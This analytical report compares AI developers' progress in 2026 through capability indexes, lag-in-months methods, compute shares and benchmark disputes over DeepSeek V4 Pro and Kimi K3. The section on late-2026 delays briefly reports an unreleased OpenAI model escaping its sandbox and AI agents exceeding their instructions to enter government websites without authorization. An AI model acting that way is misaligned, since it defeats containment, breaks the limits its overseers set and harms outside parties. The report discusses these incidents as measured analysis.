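The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

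Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks this rules out the argument, which he says could be made from public models alone, that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The increase is small compared with the confidence interval, so the internal models are more useful as evidence that progress stayed fast after the jump than for making the estimate more precise.

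METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. In April, Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. The two accounts are compatible, since METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

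When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also cautions that benchmark scores may not reflect broader real-world ability.

### Why position and speed can disagree

METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, which doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of anyone else. One developer can lead in position, by having the better model now, while another leads in speed, by improving faster. Suppose developer A's best score is 170 and rises 10 points a year, while developer B's is 165 and rises 20. A leads today, but B will close the 5-point gap in six months.

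In July, Moonshot's K3 was the strongest Chinese model, but scaling01's trendlines showed Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai. Z.ai was also improving faster than OpenAI, which scored higher but was gaining 14.3 points a year.

Anthropic had the fastest measured improvement, at 25 points a year, but more than a quarter of that came from one model, Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Without it, Anthropic's rate was 18.1 points a year.

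If a developer holds every model for the same length of time before release, its public position is out of date, but its apparent rate of improvement is accurate because every release is delayed equally. If the holding time keeps growing, the developer also appears to improve more slowly than it really does.

### Computing power as a measure

Because outsiders can't test unreleased models, some analysts look at the resources behind them, especially computing power. More chips let a developer train larger models, run more experiments and put more AI agents to work on research. Computing power is also hard to hide, since large data centers show up in satellite images and building permits.

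In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers Epoch AI had identified, and China had about 15 percent. Epoch AI's count covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain, and much has been built since. National shares also don't show which companies use the chips, because companies can rent them abroad.

A forecast from the company FutureSearch shows that comparing developers' resources can give a different answer about who is ahead than comparing their models. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model, ranked five developers from 1 (best) to 5 in five areas.

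| Developer | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Use of AI in research | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because it gave more weight to talent and the use of AI in research. It didn't say how much more. Doubling the weight of those two areas would have been enough to put Anthropic ahead, with an average of 2.1 to Google's 2.3 (lower is better).

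The forecast has held up well so far. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led both the Artificial Analysis index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, although FutureSearch had ranked the company last for computing power and data. Models from xAI, now part of SpaceX, led neither index, even though Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus 2 in September as the largest operating AI data center, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

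Computing power is an input that a developer can waste. FutureSearch noted that Meta had a huge stock of chips but called its Llama 4 model "a bust". Companies also use chips to serve customers, so two companies with equal computing power may put very different amounts into their next models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

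Computing power still matters. Anthropic has been buying enormous amounts of it, which suggests the company doesn't think talent is enough. But computing power is probably a better indicator of which developers can stay near the frontier than of which one is first.

### The delays of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, American developers postponed both training and releases. These delays affect public rankings in different ways.

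OpenAI slowed down first. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. That pause ended on October 1.

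A pause in training doesn't change a public ranking at first, because the released models stay the same. Its effect appears months later, if the next model is late or weaker than it would have been. Until then, the ranking makes the developer look stronger than its prospects justify.

Holding back a finished model has the opposite effect. While OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its place in public rankings depended on the older GPT-6 Astra. About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Someone who followed only the index would have seen no progress and then a jump, though OpenAI had a newer model for the whole period.

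Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

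The training delay won't affect Anthropic's public rank until its next generation of models would have come out. The pause on releases could lower its rank sooner, because rivals can overtake Fable 5.2 while Anthropic's staff use a better, unreleased model.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's other research continues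 in the meantime, so the company doesn't lose six weeks of progress.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that if such a wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The wait would not show up directly in any public ranking, but it would reduce the advantage Anthropic gets from having a model before anyone else.

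### Whether anyone can check a hidden lead

Critics object that people can explain away any result by claiming a hidden lead. If a Chinese model tops a public ranking, an American company's supporters can always say that the company has a better model it hasn't released.

But some of these claims can be checked later. In July, scaling01 predicted that the release of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would end talk of China catching up. He was right that stronger American models were coming, but in September those models led the best open-weight model by only 3 points on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use.

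Hinting at hidden strength also helps companies attract investors, staff and customers. Amodei's claim that Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT flatters the company and is hard to check. OpenAI may have been sincere when it warned about Astra's hacking ability, but in doing so it also told customers that a very powerful model was coming.

Still, companies sometimes have a reason to play down what they have, because admitting that a model has crossed a safety threshold can bring stricter rules and more scrutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore can't correct for a company's bias just by assuming that its models are weaker than it implies.

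A harder objection to answer is that followers hold models back too. Chinese developers may also test their models for weeks, or wait until they have enough chips to serve customers. Without knowing when they finished their models, nobody can say whether counting unreleased models would lengthen the American lead, shorten it or leave it unchanged. American developers spend longer on safety testing, which is a reason to expect a longer lead but weak evidence of how much longer.

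Evaluators working inside companies could supply the missing dates. Amodei has proposed legally requiring all frontier developers to give such evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports the idea. The evaluators would mainly check safety practices, but they would also see which models staff were using and since when.

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. METR took no payment from the company and saw data that no outsider had seen before. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information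 that could speed up other developers. METR also acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A legal right of access would reduce this problem.

An assessment of one company can't show who leads, either. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but they studied how well it monitors its internal agents, not how fast its models were improving. Comparing the two companies fairly would require similar access to both, and comparing countries would require access in China too.

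Evaluators could correct the public gap by publishing only the date when staff first used each model and its score on a shared test. Companies might resist even that, because rivals would learn what is already possible. A rumor alone prompted OpenAI to start working on Navier–Stokes.

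## How a difference in scores is turned into a lead in months

Even if every developer published its dates and scores, the lead in months would depend on which lag an analyst measured. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's best model today, from the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. An analyst can calculate the backward-looking lag from past releases, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower reaches that level.

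OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The first Chinese model to pass it in Epoch AI's data was DeepSeek's R1, released 130 days (4.3 months) later, on January 20, 2025. A chart of the gap over time can plot those 4.3 months at January 2025, as how far behind DeepSeek was, or at September 2024, as how long China would take to catch up. Two charts based on the same releases can therefore show the gap narrowing at dates that are months apart.

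The two lags usually differ on any given day. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already released the full o1, and the first Chinese model to pass o1 was one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on July 25, 2025. So on R1's launch day the backward-looking lag was 4.3 months, and the forward-looking lag turned out to be 6.1 months.

### Nearest models above and below

The 4.3 months is an upper limit because R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 139.7 to 135.8. The frontier must therefore have passed R1's level some time after o1-preview came out.

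To allow for this, an analyst can find the last frontier model that scored below the follower and the first that scored above it, and measure how long before the follower each came out. The model above R1 was o1, which scored 142.7 and came out 34 days (1.1 months) before R1. The model below came out 4.3 months before R1, so the lag was between 1.1 and 4.3 months. Drawing a straight line between the two models' scores and release dates gives an estimate of about 2.5 months.

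The main advantage of this method is that it assumes very little about how progress happens between releases. However, it gives a wide range, because the range is always as long as the time between the two releases. It also treats the scores as exact, but if R1's true ability was a few points higher or lower, its nearest neighbors might be different models.

### Trend lines

scaling01 prefers to fit a line through each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. If the leader's line rises at a steady rate, the calculation is

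lag in months = 12 × (leader's line today − follower's score) ÷ points gained per year

The follower's score can be either its best model's score or the current value of its own line. Using lines for both the leader and the follower measures them the same way and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

The shape of the line fitted to the scores has to suit the scale. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't go above 100, so scaling01 fits an S-shaped curve to them. The ECI has no ceiling, and he uses straight lines for it.

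A trend line gives the wrong lead in months when the rate of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An 8-point gap equals about 7 months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. Analysts also disagree about when the rate changed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

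The trend may be breaking again. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, which would not reach 174 until April 2027. One model isn't enough to show whether the trend has changed, but if it has, the old line now understates how far ahead the leader is.

### First to cross a fixed score

In the third method, an analyst picks some scores in advance and notes when each side first had a model at or above each one, which requires no line. Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026 give these results for the United States and China.

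| ECI score | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 14.8 |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6.2 |
| 135 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 5.3 |
| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 |
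| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | None yet | More than 4.3 |

These forward-looking lags are complete, so they involve no forecasting, but they are sensitive to luck. In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99, missing 145 by a hundredth of a point. If it had reached 145, the lag at that level would have been 5.5 months instead of 6.7. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 155 by only 0.07 points, and its 90 percent interval runs from 153.0 to 157.2. If it had fallen just short, the first American model to pass 155 would have come in February 2026, and the lag would have been 5.3 months instead of 7.1. A country that releases many models near a threshold also has more chances of a lucky score.

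The seven completed lags average about 7.5 months, but that leaves out the gap at 160 in the last row, which was still open. Gaps that take longer to close are more likely to be left out, so an average of completed lags tends to make the follower look quicker than it is. An average taken in March 2026 would have omitted the 150 mark, where China took longer than at any other level since 125.

### Kimi K3, worked through

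scaling01 applied the first two methods to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, on two different indexes. His results range from just over one month to eleven.

| Index | Method | Lag in months | What is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest models, backward | 1.2–1.6 | Nothing beyond the index scores |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines, backward | 2.9 | The curves |
| ECI | Nearest models, backward | 4.4–5.3 | K3's score |
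| ECI | Trend lines, backward | 6.1 | K3's score and the lines |
| ECI | Moonshot's own trend, forward | 8.6 | Both models' scores and the future |
| ECI | Z.ai's own trend, forward | 8.8 | Mythos Preview's score and the future |
| ECI | Trend of the best Chinese models, forward | 11 | Both models' scores and the future |

On the Artificial Analysis index, the calculation uses two release dates. Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days (1.2 months) before K3 and scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out 49 days (1.6 months) before K3 and scored lower.

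scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before it, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3's score was much closer to the older model's, and his middle estimate of the lag was 5.3 months.

Comparing the trend lines gives a lag of 6.1 months. scaling01 admits that this method could underrate K3, since a line through earlier Chinese models would hide a real jump. He doubts there was one, because K3's main novelty is its size and he doesn't think size caused the earlier breaks in trend.

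Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, almost two points higher. K3 still falls between the same two models, so the range stays at 4.4 to 5.3 months, but the middle estimate drops to 4.9. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier reached 157.3 around February 10, so by that measure K3 is 5.1 months behind. The three ECI-based methods of looking back agree to within about a month and a half.

The uncertainty in the score matters more. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the trend line is exact, K3 is 7.3 months behind at the bottom of that interval and 3.1 months behind at the top. A lag quoted to a tenth of a month is therefore useful mainly for checking the arithmetic.

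scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview. He estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161 (90 percent interval 158 to 166) by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's trend would reach 161 on December 23, 2026, and Z.ai's on December 31. The trend for the best Chinese models from any developer would not reach it until March 2027.

The 8.6 and 8.8 months run from Mythos Preview's limited release on April 7, 2026, not from the day of the forecast. When K3 came out, the forecast dates were a little over five months away. He also fixed Mythos Preview's score at 161 when calculating the intervals for these dates. If the true score was 166, Moonshot would need about four more months.

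The choice of index affects the long-term forecast even more than it affects the estimate of the current lag. scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The lag also varies by subject. K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, but ahead of every American model on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by how well they build web pages.

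### What a backward-looking lag leaves out

Most people who quote a lag mean the backward-looking one, which leaves out anything the leader has done above the follower's level. As scaling01 points out, Mythos Preview had no effect on his nearest-model estimate for K3, because K3 was far below it.

Fable 5.2 makes the same point on a larger scale. When K3 came out, it was about 5 points below the best public model on the ECI. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, K3 was almost 17 points below. Its backward-looking lag had grown too, from 4.4–5.3 months to 8.2–9.1, but only because almost four months had passed. It would have grown by exactly as much if every American developer had taken the autumn off. (Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, so these figures describe K3 and not China's current position.)

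A forward-looking lag does respond to such a jump. A developer that started from K3's 157.3 and improved by 13.8 points a year, the rate scaling01 measured for Moonshot, would reach 174 around the beginning of October 2027, almost 11 months after Fable 5.2. This estimate is rough, and a single strong release could make it wrong. Still, anyone who wants to know how long a leader's current advantage will last needs some estimate of this kind.

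### Epoch AI's averages

Single-model comparisons also depend on the date. A follower's backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until it releases a better model, and then drops. On the day before K3's launch, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, and China was 7.1 to 7.9 months behind by the nearest-model method. The next day it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By September 1, no better Chinese model had been scored, and the lag had grown to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. Articles about the gap tend to appear just after a follower launches a model, when the gap is smallest.

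Epoch AI avoids this by measuring the gap for every day and averaging the results. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the months since the leading American model was last no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. This gives the average of 7 months since 2023, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 14. The maximum comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

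Epoch AI did that calculation before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. Judging by the newer scores, the lag seems to have changed little, since China reached a score of 150 after 8.0 months and 155 after 7.1. The lag of up to nine months that Ahmed warned of in November would be somewhat longer than usual, but well within the range of the past few years.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months and 8 points is also an average, covering January 1 to May 28, 2026. In October 2025, it estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points, averaged over the period since January 2023.

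### Why 8 points is not four months

The four months and 8 points for open-weight models don't fit together as neatly as they seem to. They imply a frontier rising by 24 points a year, but it actually rose by about 14, and at that rate 8 points should be

12 × 8 ÷ 14 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. An open model that is probably a little worse can therefore count as having caught up. Epoch AI says the average lag would be six months if it required the open model's central score to be higher.

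The 8-point gap is the average difference between the two best central scores, with no such allowance. It therefore measures something different from the four months, and dividing the 8 points by the four months doesn't give the speed of the frontier. At 14 points a year, the two months that the lenient rule takes off equal about 2.3 points.

The remaining difference, between 6 and 6.9 months, is within the margin of error. The 90 percent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and 7 points at 14 points a year is six months. The frontier also rises in steps, so over five months it can easily be above or below a smooth line.

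The lenient rule suits someone who wants to know when an open model might have been as good as a closed one, such as an official worried about misuse, while the strict rule is better for claiming that open models have definitely caught up. Epoch AI thinks its figures may understate the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

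A gap in points can also be converted into a difference in task length, which is more concrete than months. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that when the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can handle. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain takes a little over four months. If the relationship still holds, an 8-point lead means that the leader can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival can.

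### Which date to count from

Every method needs a date for each model, and some models have more than one. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI's data lists both dates.

The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on January 27, 2026. China took 9.4 months to catch up if we count from o3's release, or 13.2 months if we count from its announcement. The 3.8-month difference comes entirely from the choice of start date, and it is nearly as large as the whole lag that Epoch AI reported for open models.

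The release date is better for most purposes, because outsiders could test the model from then on and the released version may have differed from the one OpenAI had announced. The announcement date better reflects what OpenAI was capable of in December 2024. As with holding times, the dates for both developers have to come from the same stage.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The same methods work for two companies, but the gaps are smaller and each method's weaknesses are easier to see. Anthropic was first to 130 on Epoch AI's scale, by 2.8 months, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI was then first to every 5-point mark from 135 to 160, by 1.5 to 6.0 months and by about four months on average.

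Two scores just below a threshold account for much of that. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 the following February. If both had scored a few hundredths of a point more, OpenAI's lead would have been 3.6 months instead of 6.0 at 150, and 1.8 months instead of 4.1 at 155. Its average lead would have fallen to about 3.4 months. Counting limited releases could also change the order at 160, since Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161, to partners 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

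The nearest-model method shows a sharper change. On June 8, 2026, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.8, which was between 3.1 and 4.0 months behind OpenAI. The next day Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored 162.5, slightly above GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7. That put Anthropic ahead on score, and OpenAI's backward-looking lag was at most 12 days, the time since Opus 4.8 was released. The intervals around the two scores overlap almost entirely, so it isn't clear that the order had changed.

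Leads at the top are usually short, and not much longer than the error in measuring them. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. At 14 points a year, that difference works out to a lead of more than four months. Measured backward on the day Fable 5.2 came out, however, OpenAI's lag was probably close to zero, because Anthropic had probably not released anything better than Astra before then. Epoch AI's new statistical method gives Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A model's score, and so its position in time, can also change after release even if the model stays the same, because Epoch AI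 refits the whole index as new results come in. Astra scored 166 when it first took the top place on the index, and the three points it has gained since are worth about two and a half months at the same rate.

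## Why tests of the same model disagree about its rank

Estimates of how many months a model is behind depend on which tests are chosen and how they are run, so two careful evaluators can reach quite different results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro, estimated that the model was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026. CAISI thought the benchmark scores in that report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. But in CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

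DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data. It came from a passage about reasoning, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For work as an agent, DeepSeek wrote only that V4 Pro approached Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, in internal tests. CAISI's eight months is an overall figure that also covers hacking and abstract reasoning, so part of the disagreement is about which abilities to count. The top of DeepSeek's range is only two months short of CAISI's figure.

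### Three benchmarks behind most of the dispute

Opus 4.6 is a convenient yardstick because DeepSeek and CAISI both reported scores for it. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Reported by | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | DeepSeek | 90 | 91 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics contest) | DeepSeek | 95 | 96 | – |
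| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | CAISI | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | DeepSeek | 81 | 81 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | CAISI | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 at similar rates in DeepSeek's and CAISI's tests, but its largest losses were bigger in CAISI's. It won on 8 of the 21 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores, and on 4 of CAISI's 9. Its largest loss on a percentage-scored benchmark in DeepSeek's table was about 10 points, on a test with very long documents. In CAISI's suite, it lost by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2.

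Most of the disagreement comes from those three benchmarks. An equally weighted average of CAISI's five domains gives V4 Pro 63 percent, Opus 4.6 71 percent and GPT-5.5 83 percent. Leaving out the three benchmarks removes the hacking and abstract reasoning domains entirely and raises the averages to 84, 85 and 89 percent. These figures are only a rough check, because CAISI fits a statistical model instead of averaging. On the remaining benchmarks, V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, which is two months older. CAISI reached the same conclusion from DeepSeek's own data.

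V4 Pro did badly on PortBench, which is private, and on CAISI's version of ARC-AGI-2, which is at least partly private. But it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so training on public tests would not fully explain where it did well and where it did badly. DeepSeek may have put less work into hacking than into mathematics.

CAISI and DeepSeek had two benchmarks in common. Their scores on GPQA Diamond agree almost exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score was 7 points lower than DeepSeek's for V4 Pro but only 2 points lower for Opus 4.6. CAISI's standard error for V4 Pro was 2.8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 7-point difference. DeepSeek used its own harness with two tools, up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI used a standard agent with a budget of 500,000 tokens, by its own weighted count. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark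 tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget.

### How far to trust CAISI's figure

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them after seeing V4 Pro's scores. It ran the model on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in the setup.

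That last check shows that the model was working properly when it answered questions, but it doesn't test the harness, and the two sides' scores differ on the one agent benchmark they both ran. A suite fixed in advance can also favor one side by accident. CAISI's uncertainty figure for V4 Pro's rating reflects the tasks it ran and doesn't measure how the rating would change with a different suite.

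One objection to PortBench is that outsiders can't inspect it. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description, and by July it had published a short one. According to that description, the score is the largest share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which is a good reason to keep most of them secret, though perhaps not all.

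Another objection is that nine benchmarks are not many. Hacking and abstract reasoning together carry 40 percent of the weight, but each has only one benchmark in the table, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI fitted its overall scale on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, which helps establish how hard the tasks are but adds no results for V4 Pro in the two domains where it did worst.

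A similar dispute followed over Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16. Z.ai wrote that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when they used similar numbers of tokens. It reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability at the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. At least in CAISI's harness, GLM-5.2 was well behind Opus 4.8 on both a private coding test, PortBench (42 percent to 61), and a public one, SWE-bench Verified (75 percent to 87).

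To get good results from GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics benchmarks. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. On contests where every strong model scores above 90 percent, that difference can move a model from first place to last.

### Public and private benchmarks

An analysis from May 2026 compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It used a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how much later the first open model reached each threshold than the first closed model. This gave about 110 data points. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew afterward.

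The most likely explanation is that developers of open models fail to remove test questions from their training data, tune their models for the tests that everyone reports, or both. This is speculation, but the gap may be even larger on real work than on private benchmarks, because the big closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, and probably pay relatively less attention to benchmark scores.

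Several problems could make the private gap look too large:

- To keep private questions from leaking, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them with subtle faults. This would hurt open models most on exactly the private tests.
- Some private sets were not fully private. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, and evaluators sent ARC-AGI tasks to closed models through their developers' interfaces. If closed models gained from this, they reached each score earlier than they should have.
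- All three benchmarks in the reasoning category were private, so some of the difference may be due to the subject and not the secrecy.

The data were also uneven. In the paper's own audit, only 6 of the 17 benchmarks had scores from a single independent evaluator who tested every model in a comparable way. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which data points to keep, and the researchers overruled it only to accept points it had rejected.

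Still, the direction of the difference between public and private tests is probably right. CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself, so faults at an outside hosting company can't explain the result on PortBench. The size of the difference is much less certain.

Testers can also look for leaked questions by giving models a new edition of an old test. The blogger gleech compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. Chinese models lost 21 percent of their score on the newer edition and Western models lost 10 percent, although humans did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. If the two groups were alike, a difference this large would turn up about 9 times in 100. Data from two other groups of testers gave much smaller differences, 19 percent against 16 percent and 11.2 percent against 10.8 percent. gleech isn't worried by this, because those groups tested many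 weak models. But the result needs to hold for other samples of models too if it is to show that Chinese models in general adapt less well to new questions.

### Kimi K3's high and low rankings

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an even wider spread of rankings in July 2026. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that it came first on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, with 1,678 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,634. By Arena's formula, K3 would win about 56 percent of votes between the two. Axios reported that K3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking.

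According to Scientific American, K3 was generally ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks, but behind Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. ExploitBench tests models only on attacking flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

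| Measure | Sample | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 41 tasks | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks ending in full control of the target | 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 10 attempts by K3 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in "The Last Ones" | 10 attempts each | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

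Shen (2026) reports the 76 percent in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the assessment didn't name the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the zero for GLM-5.2 and suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking, though this is only a hypothesis.

Ten attempts are not many, but enough to show a large difference. If K3 and the best American model were equally good, a split as lopsided as 1 success against 7 would happen only about one time in fifty. K3's overall hacking level is less certain because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone. The way K3 was hosted allowed them to run only some of their tests.

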